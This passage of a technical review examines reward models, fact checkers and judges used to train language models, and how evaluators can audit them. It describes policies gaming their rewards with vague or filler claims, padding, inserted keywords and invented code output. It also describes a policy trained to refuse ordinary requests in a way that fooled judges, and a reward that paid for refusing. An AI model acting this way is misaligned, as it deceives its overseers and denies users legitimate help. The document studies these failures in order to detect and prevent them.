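Li and colleagues used PrefBERT and three other scorers to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One was GRM-Llama-3B, a preference reward model about 20 times PrefBERT's size. The other two were ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference, and BERTScore, which compares their meaning. GPT-4 and human annotators then rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5.

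| Reward | Average words | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 182 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 180 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |

GPT-4 rated the policies trained on PrefBERT and GRM-Llama-3B almost equally, but people rated the GRM policy well below the untrained model because its answers were so long. By step 60, its answers were already reaching the 1,024-token limit. Testing the reward model on padded copies of ordinary answers might well have exposed GRM-Llama-3B's preference for length before anyone spent the extra ten hours its training took.

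PrefBERT's advantage over the untrained model was small. Four of the researchers did the human ratings, although they could not see which model had written each answer. A bigger limitation is that PrefBERT needs a reference, so it could give a low score to an essay that argues well for a different conclusion. It is also unclear whether PrefBERT, which has a 1,024-token limit, would work for texts of several thousand words.

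### Changes that should not matter

A reward model can rank texts correctly for the wrong reasons. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed RewardBench's prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not have affected which answer was better. Some changes were trivial, such as adding spaces around punctuation or putting quotation marks around both answers, while others paraphrased the text or introduced typos. Accuracy fell for every type of reward model they tested, sometimes to below chance.

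A reward model can score well on a benchmark by using a shortcut. In RewardBench's mathematics items, correct solutions always presented the final answer in one format and wrong solutions in another. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so it had apparently relied partly on the format.

Reward models can be trained to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. On ordinary chat items, altering the text then lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 points instead of 15.3, and the training helped with changes other than paraphrasing. Accuracy on the unaltered items fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. That drop seems acceptable for a scorer meant for training, since policies trained with the more stable scorer wrote better answers, winning up to 59% of comparisons.

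Testing for stability alone is not enough, because a scorer that gives every text the same score is perfectly stable. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a better criterion, which requires a measure to react more strongly to damaged texts than to the heaviest harmless paraphrasing of the same texts. The paper tests nine kinds of damage, including reordering, repetition, topic drift and contradiction. MAUVE, a common measure, failed this test with its usual GPT-2 features, moving by 27.6 units for contradictions and 27.3 for paraphrases. Liu and colleagues' own measure passed for all nine kinds, but it compares whole collections of texts and so cannot supply a reward for a single answer.

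### A test set for a combined reward

Edited copies of a text help to diagnose a single reward, and they can also test a system with separate rewards for structure, facts, writing quality and relevance. A team could take several hundred texts written by the policy it plans to train and make six edited copies of each. Using the policy's own texts matters because the scorer will have to distinguish between them.

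| Edit | Reward that should fall | Rewards that should stay about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Move whole paragraphs | Discourse structure | Factual precision |
| Repeat a passage in different words | Discourse structure, or a repetition penalty | Factual precision and detail level |
| Insert impressive keywords | Writing quality | Factual precision, if the sentences remain true |
| Swap dates | Factual precision | Writing quality |
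| Add true but irrelevant sentences | Relevance | Factual precision, which may rise slightly |
| Paraphrase the whole text | None | All |

Moving paragraphs is a harder test than shuffling every sentence. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) found that language models mostly recognised fully shuffled texts but did less well when blocks of sentences moved together. If moving paragraphs also changes the factual precision score, the claim extractor has probably attached a pronoun to the wrong person, which is worth fixing before training.

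**Paraphrased repetition.** The repeated passage should be reworded enough to avoid an n-gram penalty, as LongWriter-Zero's policy learned to do. People need to check the scorer's reaction, but they can miss repetition too. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), both GPT-3.5 and human annotators overlooked redundant text despite explicit instructions to consider it. The repetition should not raise the detail level. If it does, the fact checker is counting the same claim twice.

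One test inserts three or four keywords, such as "quantum entanglement", into a text where they add no meaning. The discourse reward should barely change. If the writing score rose, the reward model would have the same fault that LongWriter-Zero found only after training had begun.

**Swapped dates.** Each text needs versions with a wrong date near the beginning, in the middle and near the end. A control could keep the original date but change its format, for example from "14 March" to "March 14". The discourse reward should stay the same if the wrong date is plausible, but it may reasonably fall if the date makes the order of events impossible, such as a canal opening before its construction begins.

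**Irrelevant sentences.** Adding irrelevant sentences can raise the factual reward even when the checker makes no mistakes. Under the precision term F / (T + 1), an answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.784. Ten true but irrelevant claims raise this to 0.820, so the relevance reward has to fall by more than the gain. Judges may not lower it enough. In one LongJudgeBench case, an answer of about 12,000 tokens to a computational chemistry problem had only a few sentences that addressed the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

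Farrow and colleagues' procedure is a good example of how to check the edits. A program confirmed that each edited answer differed only in the declared places, another language model confirmed that the error was present and mattered, and clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs.

The number of texts determines how small a weakness the test can reveal. If a scorer detects 80% of swapped dates in 100 texts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 400 texts, it is about 4. Comparing detection at the beginning, middle and end of the text requires that many texts for each position.

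The team should score every edit with each reward separately and then with the combined reward. A fact checker may correctly lower its score for a swapped date, but the combined reward may still hardly change because factuality has too little weight.

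## Training when the fact checker makes mistakes

Even a fact checker that does well in tests will reject some true claims and accept some false ones. How much this harms training depends less on how often the checker errs than on whether its errors follow a pattern the policy can learn.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a checker accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, regardless of their subject or wording. If a share p of an answer's claims is true, the checker will on average report a precision of

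0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

| True precision | Average reported precision |
|---|---|
| 60% | 66% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

More accurate answers still score higher on average, but the differences between their average scores shrink to 60% of their true size. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would undo this shrinkage if scores didn't also vary by chance. The division magnifies that random variation too. With 50 claims per answer, an answer with 80% precision outscores one with 60% precision about 94% of the time, but one with 76% precision only about 58% of the time. Over many updates, these random errors mostly cancel.

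Now suppose the checker also accepts every vague claim, such as "the company had a lasting influence on its industry". A wholly vague answer scores 100%, while a specific answer with no errors averages 90%. If 70% of a policy's specific claims are true, replacing a tenth of them with vague ones raises its score by 2.8 points. The policy would have to raise its precision by 4.7 points to get the same gain from accuracy. The vaguer answers in each group will therefore tend to score higher, and the policy will become vaguer, as the policy trained on VeriScore did in the Binary RAR experiments.

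Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the prompt or output. They trained small models on sums with decimals and planted faults in the program that checked the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy reached 85.6% without a fault, levelled off at 64.3% when the program accepted any output containing "Certainly", and collapsed to 0.6% when it accepted any output containing "python".

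When the trigger word was "python", the models learned to write code and invent its output, which ruined the arithmetic. With "Certainly", they reasoned much as before, but their outputs soon earned full reward whether or not they were right, so the models had little left to learn from. The damage depended on how often a model wrote the trigger before training and how much extra reward it earned. Vague claims probably rank high on both, since every policy already writes some.

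Another planted fault, closer to fact-checking, made the program accept answers that were nearly right. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer. A fact checker that overlooks dates that are off by a year or two could have the same effect.

Systematic false rejections usually did less harm in these experiments, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. One answered in Chinese to get past a checker that rejected English. In factual writing, however, a model can avoid false rejections by saying nothing. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two checkers for training a model to answer questions or abstain. With a checker based on fixed rules, the model abstained on the vast majority of questions. Its hallucination rate was lower than when a language model did the checking (3.6% compared with 19.4%), but so was its truthfulness score (−3.6 compared with 37.2).

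### The dispute over noise

Researchers disagree about how much error training can survive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that it can survive a great deal. Their theory covers pass-or-fail rewards with random errors and depends on one number:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

The checker in the first example has a J of 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6. If b is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, then in the simplest case GRPO changes it at a rate of

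−η × (J / σ) × [b(1 − b)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Above zero, wrong answers become rarer. At zero, the policy drifts, and below zero it gets worse. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the rate of learning but not its fate, provided J is positive.

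Researchers tested the effect of checker mistakes by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the verdicts on its solutions. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
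| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results support the prediction about direction, but they do not establish that noisy training eventually catches up, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped at 1,410 steps. The two runs with a J of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. A plausible reason, based on the formula, is that when most answers are wrong, accepting 70% of them makes the rewards vary more, which increases σ and slows learning.

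These runs had no KL penalty. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that adding one would make the policy settle at a point that depends on J, so a noisier checker would leave the policy permanently less accurate. This matters for rewards that depend on the penalty, such as Binary RAR.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the evidence that training is robust to errors. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained on supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems did almost as well as one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16.4% of these supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed the right ones, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the rest scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than when trained on correct answers, and no better than when the reward checked only the format of the answer.

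Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced the wrong answers in this dataset, so it already tended to give them. Its average reward was 149% higher with these answers than with correct ones, and training reinforced its existing mistakes. Human errors also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models trained on the corrected set were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the original.

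Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the disagreement by separating the kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes steadily reduce accuracy, and false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. In their account, the structure of the errors determines which of these effects occurs, and the error rate determines how severe it is.

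This explanation fits the evidence better than either position alone, but it does not account for everything. In one of the studies reviewed, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

### What carries over to web pages

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Zhu and Kang say their conclusions may not hold for open-ended tasks. Fact-checking long texts differs from mathematics and code in several ways, some of them helpful.

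A mathematics answer usually gets one verdict, whereas a long text gets dozens, so random errors partly average out within each text. GRPO also cancels errors that affect a whole group equally. If a search finds almost nothing about an obscure novelist, every biography of that novelist will lose about the same amount of reward. The policy will learn little from that prompt, but it won't learn to prefer the worse biographies.

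A fact checker's error becomes a problem for training when one answer can avoid it and the others cannot, for example by replacing facts about a novelist's life with general remarks about the period. The error is then systematic, even though it began with a failed search.

Language models also learn from the same web pages that fact checkers consult. If many pages repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the policy may state it and the checker may find support for it. Similarly, the wrong labels in the dataset that Zhu and Kang studied matched the model's own mistakes. The risk is greater with a scorer built from the base model, such as Li and colleagues' truthfulness scorer.

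A checker's error rates may also change during training, so a good test result beforehand does not guarantee a useful signal later. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, in a test outside reinforcement learning, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If the checker in the first example went from rejecting 70% of false claims to 17%, J would fall from 0.6 to 0.07.

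Knowing the checker's error rates does not help much. A developer could estimate true precision by subtracting 0.3 from the reported figure and dividing by 0.6, but GRPO's normalisation already makes this adjustment. A single pair of rates also cannot describe a checker that treats vague and specific claims differently. Zhu and Kang tried a more sophisticated correction and supplied it with the true error rate, but it did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO.

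### Weighting verdicts by their evidence

A more promising approach is to give less weight to doubtful verdicts. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, do this for each claim and also direct the result to the tokens that made the claim. Their method checks a model's written reasoning against supplied Wikipedia passages:

1. GPT-4o extracts the claims and identifies the tokens each one came from.
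2. A small verifier gives each claim a score h from 0 to 1, which becomes r = 2h − 1. A supported claim has a positive r and a contradicted one a negative r.
3. The system removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and scores the claim again. The change in r is Δ.
4. The verdict receives a weight w = σ((Δ − 0.16) / 0.2), where σ is again the logistic function.
5. The average of w × r over all the claims becomes the factual part of the reward.
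6. The claim's tokens receive an advantage of (1 − w)A + w × r × |A|, where A is the advantage of the whole answer.

The idea is that a sound verdict should change when its main evidence is removed. In a pilot study, Xie and colleagues tested three verifiers and found that, for each one, verdicts that depended more on the evidence were more accurate. The following invented examples all come from an answer with an advantage of +1.4.

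| Claim | h with all evidence | h without the closest sentence | Weight | Contribution w × r | Token advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, with support in one sentence | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.99 | +0.89 | +1.26 |
| Vague but accepted | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.33 | +0.30 | +1.35 |
| False, and contradicted by one sentence | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.96 | −0.77 | −1.02 |
| Invented, and not covered by the evidence | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.35 | −0.28 | +0.51 |

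The vague claim contributes only a third as much to the reward as the specific one, which weakens the incentive to be vague. The contradicted claim becomes less probable even though the answer as a whole did well. But the invented claim still becomes more probable, because removing an irrelevant sentence barely changes its score. This would be a serious gap in web-based checking, where the evidence is often inconclusive. A true claim supported by several sentences would also get a low weight, because removing one would leave the others.

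Xie and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, FARCA averaged 25.4 over four hallucination tests, compared with 23.2 for ordinary GRPO and 23.6 for the best earlier factual-feedback method. Giving every verdict full weight lowered the average to 24.4, as did spreading the feedback over whole sentences, so weighting the verdicts and targeting the feedback more narrowly each help a little. FARCA also scored ten points higher than GRPO on a mathematics test, though the mathematics problems received no factual feedback, so something else may have differed between the runs. The factual tests called for short answers, and web searches for a long report would supply much messier evidence than Wikipedia passages chosen for each question.

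*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) guards against vagueness more directly. In its reward, each supported claim adds 1 − ε and each unsupported one subtracts ε, but the whole answer receives −1 if its score for relevance, verifiability or faithfulness is too low. The choice of ε has to allow for the checker's errors. With the checker from the first example, a claim with probability t of being true adds 0.3 + 0.6t − ε on average. If ε is below 0.3, even a claim that is certainly false raises the expected reward. Discouraging claims with less than a 70% chance of being true would require an ε of 0.72.

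### Training a better checker

When the first search misses necessary evidence, better evidence would help more than better weighting. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide what to search for, which pages to open and when to stop. The trained model labels a claim as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or lacking enough evidence.

The model first learned to imitate 4,361 successful investigations by a larger model. GPT-5.1 had reviewed the steps in these investigations and corrected some of them. The model then trained with a version of GRPO on 7,483 claims it had not solved reliably. A correct verdict earned 1 point, with small bonuses for correct formatting and efficient searching.

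| Checker | Three familiar benchmarks | Three unfamiliar benchmarks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 58.8% | 42.4% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with search | 73.8% | 56.1% | 65.0% |
| OpenFC | 84.1% | 56.7% | 70.4% |

OpenFC's lead over GPT-5.4 comes almost entirely from benchmarks whose training claims were used to train it. On the other benchmarks, the two were nearly tied, and both were wrong more than 40% of the time. Nobody seems to have used OpenFC as a reward. It makes about nine searches and page visits per claim, so a training run with 16,000 answers of 50 claims each would need about 7 million searches and page visits.

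A more accurate checker may not provide a better reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics checker that was far more accurate than a standard one but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another study, a policy learned to exploit a fine-tuned checker that wrote out its verdicts.

A slow checker might be more useful for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty program with a perfect one. When they used the perfect one every ten steps, training was delayed instead of plateauing, but preventing collapse required using it every second step, and even then the models kept producing the trigger. OpenFC is far from perfect, so using it occasionally would probably achieve less than the perfect program did.

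### Detecting outliers and limiting optimisation

Some remedies look for signs of reward hacking without checking any claims. Miao and colleagues developed InfoRM, a preference reward model trained to compress each text into a small internal representation that keeps what helps predict human preferences and discards as much else as possible. In this representation, outputs that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the outputs the language model wrote before reinforcement learning.

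They measure the gap with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where normal outputs vary little. During training, the reward becomes

r − γ × distance

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The share of outputs that are statistical outliers also gives developers a warning and a possible reason to stop.

GPT-4 compared responses from Llama2-7B policies to a set of helpfulness prompts. The policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty won 59.8% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 10.9%. Most of that gain came from InfoRM. Against a policy trained with InfoRM alone, the policy trained with both won 28.2% of comparisons, lost 24.2%, and tied the rest. GPT-4 both judged the responses and detected reward hacking, so human ratings would have been useful.

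The method treats the earlier outputs as normal and departures from them as suspect. This suits exploits such as inserting "quantum entanglement" everywhere, but is less suited to factual errors, because policies already make many false claims before training, often in ordinary prose. It could also penalise a text for being unusually well organised. Developers also cannot simply add the distance to an existing scorer, because Miao and colleagues did not see the same pattern in standard reward models.

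*HARVE* (2026) instead edits an already trained reward model. It compares the model's internal representations of good answers and hacked versions, finds the directions associated with hacking, and removes their influence on the score. This requires examples of the exploits but no further training.

Developers can also limit how hard they optimise a flawed reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and a scorer picks one. As n grows, the scorer is more likely to pick an answer that it overrates. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as n increases or changes direction once. If it rises and then falls, their HedgeTune method can find the peak.

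HedgeTune needs samples with true quality scores, which for long reports would mean expensive human fact-checking. The proof also covers only selection, whereas training changes the policy. The usual limits on training are a stronger KL penalty or fewer steps, but neither can make a misleading checker informative.

### Adversarial and uncertainty-aware rewards

Wu and colleagues saw keywords and repetition in LongWriter-Zero and suggested resisting them with adversarial and uncertainty-aware objectives. An uncertainty-aware objective gives the reward less weight when the scorer is uncertain. FARCA does this through its weights. Another method is to train several reward models and reduce the reward when their scores disagree. But scorers often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading LLM judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

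Adversarial training exposes a scorer to inputs designed to fool it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) used reward models trained this way to train two Llama policies. These policies stayed closer to their starting points than those trained with an ordinary reward model, and an LLM judge preferred their answers. No published work appears to test this approach on texts of several thousand words.

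Experiments with LLM judges suggest that retraining a judge on its mistakes can work but needs repeating. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers fine-tuned a judge on tokens that had made it approve wrong answers. The average number of false acceptances during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and training no longer collapsed. A new search still found tokens that made the improved judges approve wrong answers 8.75% to 31% of the time.

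Developers would do the equivalent for a fact checker by collecting vague, half-true and misleading claims from the policy during training, having people label them, and retraining the checker on them. They would have to do this several times in a run, because the policy's exploits would change after each retraining.

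## Checking whether the trained model improved

A policy's reward usually rises during training whether or not its writing improves, so developers need measurements that weren't used in training. Published gains need checking too. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reran five methods for making language models more factual, tested them under the same conditions, and found almost no improvement.

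### Five methods on one model

The five methods are FLAME, KnowRL, FactGRPO, FactAlign and FAITH. FactGRPO is the study's name for Chen and colleagues' reward for precision, detail and relevance. FactAlign learns from whole answers and single sentences labelled as desirable or undesirable. FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer and adds that estimate to the prompt.

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each result in its original setting, but fully reproduced none of them. FLAME again made biographies more accurate than ordinary preference training did, but its win rate against the ordinarily trained model was 37.7%, below the published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model was better than the model it was trained from, but a version that Amatya and colleagues trained without some of the original data was worse.

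They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods. They used VeriScore to check the biographies the trained models wrote and their answers to Alpaca-Fact, a set of factual instructions on many topics. A language model also labelled each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt, and a second precision score gave no credit for irrelevant claims.

| Model | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | With relevance filter | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | With relevance filter |
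|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because its biographies are very short, averaging three words compared with 274 for the untrained model.

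The filter changes the ranking of the other five models. The untrained model falls from the highest precision on biographies to the second lowest. FactGRPO rises from third to first on biographies but falls from first to joint last on Alpaca-Fact. Most of these differences are not statistically significant. Apart from FAITH's three-word answers, the only significant gain was in FactGRPO's combined score for precision and recall on biographies, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342 with the filter. That gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised the number of claims that counts as full recall from 20 to 23.

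The study is better evidence that the published gains are fragile than that the methods cannot work, because it trained each method only once and usually for less time than the original developers did. It also updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

### Filler claims

For each method that produced long answers, between 36% and 46% of the biographies contained filler claims, which are true but don't help answer the prompt. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer.

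Given a prompt for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model replied that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous designers. The factual part of the reward was 0.93. The relevance part was zero, but it could have added at most 0.1 to the reward.

An honest attempt would probably have scored much lower. If it made 25 claims about Suarez and 8 had support, its factual score would be 8/26, or 0.31, and the full relevance bonus would raise its total to 0.41. An answer that only admitted ignorance would make no claims, so it would score at most 0.1. GRPO would therefore reinforce the remarks about gardening over either alternative.

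This shows that filler raises the reward, but not that training produced the filler. In the study, the untrained model made an average of 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per biography, and the FactGRPO model made 1.1. On Alpaca-Fact, the averages were 4.0 and 4.4. The policy had also barely begun to exploit the reward, which rose only from 0.704 to 0.718 over the 400 steps of the first run.

The filter probably marks too many claims as irrelevant. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the filter's labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the filter's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels.

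VeriScore's errors were similarly lopsided. The two annotators confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts and 65% of its "unsupported" ones. Applying those rates to the untrained model's biographies would raise their precision from 35% to about 57%. This correction is rough, but it is much larger than most of the differences between methods.

### What the original results still show

Chen and colleagues had reported that their relevance term kept answers helpful. The two studies used the same weights (0 for detail and 0.1 for relevance) and measured precision with VeriScore. They differed in the amount of training and in how they measured relevance.

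| | Chen and colleagues | Amatya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One pass over about 4,000 questions, updating the whole model | 400 steps, about 11% as much, updating added parameters |
| Precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.1% → 34.2% |
| Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.0 → 10.1 |
| Measure of relevance | GPT-4o's preference between whole answers | A label for each claim |
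| Effect of adding the relevance term | Win rate 43.5% → 54.4% | No measurable benefit |

The shorter run gives little evidence of the relevance term's effect over a full run, so Chen and colleagues have the better evidence that the term helps on average. But a model can win often and still write filler, because GPT-4o may choose an answer that is good overall even if it ends with two irrelevant paragraphs. GPT-4o may also choose general remarks over an invented life story. Chen and colleagues' model won 59.8% of comparisons on biographies, where the original model had made many unsupported claims.

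It is still disputed whether a bonus of 0.1 for the whole answer is enough to discourage filler when the policy knows little about the subject. The Suarez example suggests that it isn't. Neither study labelled the relevance of individual claims in the fully trained model's answers, which would be the most direct test.

### KnowRL's payment for refusing

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models on short factual questions. Their reward adds together the share of supported facts in the model's reasoning, a score for its answer (+2 if correct, +1 for a refusal and −1 if wrong), and a small term for format.

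Amatya and colleagues point out what the answer scores encourage. If the policy has probability p of being right, an attempt earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Answering earns less on average than the 1 point for refusing whenever p, the probability that the answer is correct, is below two-thirds. The 7-billion-parameter model that Ren and colleagues trained answered only about 2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, so refusing was nearly always the better choice.

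The next table gives their results on 300 SimpleQA questions. Every trained version also had the format term.

| Reward | Wrong | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.0% | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| Facts in the reasoning | 80.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |
| Answer score | 60.7% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| Both (KnowRL) | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| Both, with −1 for refusing | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |

After KnowRL training, the model gave 61 fewer wrong answers and still got five right. This abstention is useful, but the improvement came mostly from rewarding the model for refusing to answer. Training it with the fact check on its reasoning but without the answer score slightly increased the number of wrong answers.

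The model that Ren and colleagues released refuses to answer far more often than it did before training. Amatya and colleagues tested it on 500 SimpleQA questions with the original accuracy measure, which leaves out refusals. Before training, the model answered 449 questions and got nine right, an accuracy of 2.0%. After training, it answered 35 and got two right, so its measured accuracy rose to 5.7% even though it gave fewer correct answers.

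The refusal rate also depended heavily on the training settings. With the published settings and an initial imitation stage, the model refused about 0.2% of the time by the end of training. Without that stage, or with the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the published one, it refused at least 96% of the time.

KnowRL's reward does not suit long answers, because it needs a known correct answer to compare against. On the shared benchmark, the KnowRL model made the most claims per biography and had significantly lower precision than the untrained model.

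### When a second evaluator helps

A policy learns to exploit the weaknesses of the scorer it trains against, so a different scorer may detect flaws that the first one misses. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict the next line of everyday conversations. Another copy of the same model judged how well each prediction matched the meaning and content of the real line.

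The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the policy had learned to write long replies, ask needless questions, repeat recent lines, and offer several possible replies in parentheses. Filters and a length score stopped some of this, but other exploits took their place. Two people then compared the predictions with the real lines without knowing which were which. The untrained model won 36.5% of the comparisons, and the models trained with the judge won none.

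All the exploits worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, though Gandhi and colleagues don't say by how much. The two judges had agreed reasonably well on ordinary dialogue, with correlations above 0.5. Judges that agree on ordinary text can therefore still react differently to a policy's exploits, which was an advantage here.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, also found that stronger judges were harder to hack, using school mathematics problems with known answers. When a judge with 1.5 billion parameters supplied the reward, the share of a small policy's test answers that it accepted rose from 68% to 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%.

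Testing a trained model with a stronger judge may not reveal whether it improved. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a small judge that had learned to imitate the reasoning of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The policy learned to decline ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that made it look correct. This also fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

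The small judges' imitation of gpt-oss-120b may explain part of this. When small judges were trained without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the policies trained against them received inflated scores only from those judges. But imitation cannot explain why GPT-4.1 also gave inflated scores to outputs that used the same strategy.

Other work suggests that language models share many blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their mistakes overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Song (2026) reports in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

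*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made when grading research tasks, and found that they overlapped by only 16.1% on average. A second model can evidently catch many errors that the first one misses. But these were ordinary grading mistakes. Training rewards a policy for outputs that fool its judge, and the low overlap may not hold for those.

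Two checkers can also miss the same problem because they follow the same procedure. Chen and colleagues used different language models in the training and test versions of VeriScore, but both versions would count a true statement about garden design as a success in a biography of Diego Suarez, so neither could detect filler.

Changing the source of evidence makes a bigger difference. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points, and FactGRPO and FLAME went from scoring below the untrained model to scoring above it. The Wikipedia score is not necessarily closer to the truth, since an article leaves out many true facts. A method that ranks higher with only one source still needs a human check.

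### An audit procedure

Developers can start an audit with a few hundred prompts kept out of training. The original model and each saved version of the policy answer the same prompts, so differences in prompt difficulty don't bias the comparison.

| Measure | Exploit it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Precision from a checker with different models and evidence | Claims that suit the training checker's habits or sources |
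| Total and supported claims per answer | Higher precision from saying less |
| Supported claims after relevance filtering | Filler |
| Length, and the share of repeated or paraphrased passages | Padding, and one fact counted several times |
| Refusals, and correct answers as a share of all prompts | Higher accuracy from answering fewer questions |
| Blind human comparison of whole answers | Tricks that fool every automatic judge, and accurate answers that don't help |
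| Reading the highest-rewarded answers | Exploits that nobody thought to measure |

The number of claims per answer matters as much as precision, because a model that makes very few claims can appear to have improved. One precision of 37.4%, for example, came with only 0.6 claims per answer. Evaluators also need to state how they score answers without claims. FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact was 10.1% when those answers scored zero and 78.1% when they were excluded.

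Developers need to run automatic checkers more than once. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. Developers should also set the number of claims that counts as full recall before they see any results.

Human fact-checking is the most expensive part of the evaluation. Min and colleagues estimated in 2023 that it cost $4 per biography, and no newer figure seems to have replaced theirs. At that price, checking 200 biographies from before training and 200 from after would cost $1,600. If the cost rises with the number of claims, a report with 200 claims would cost about $29 to check, and 400 such reports would cost nearly $12,000.

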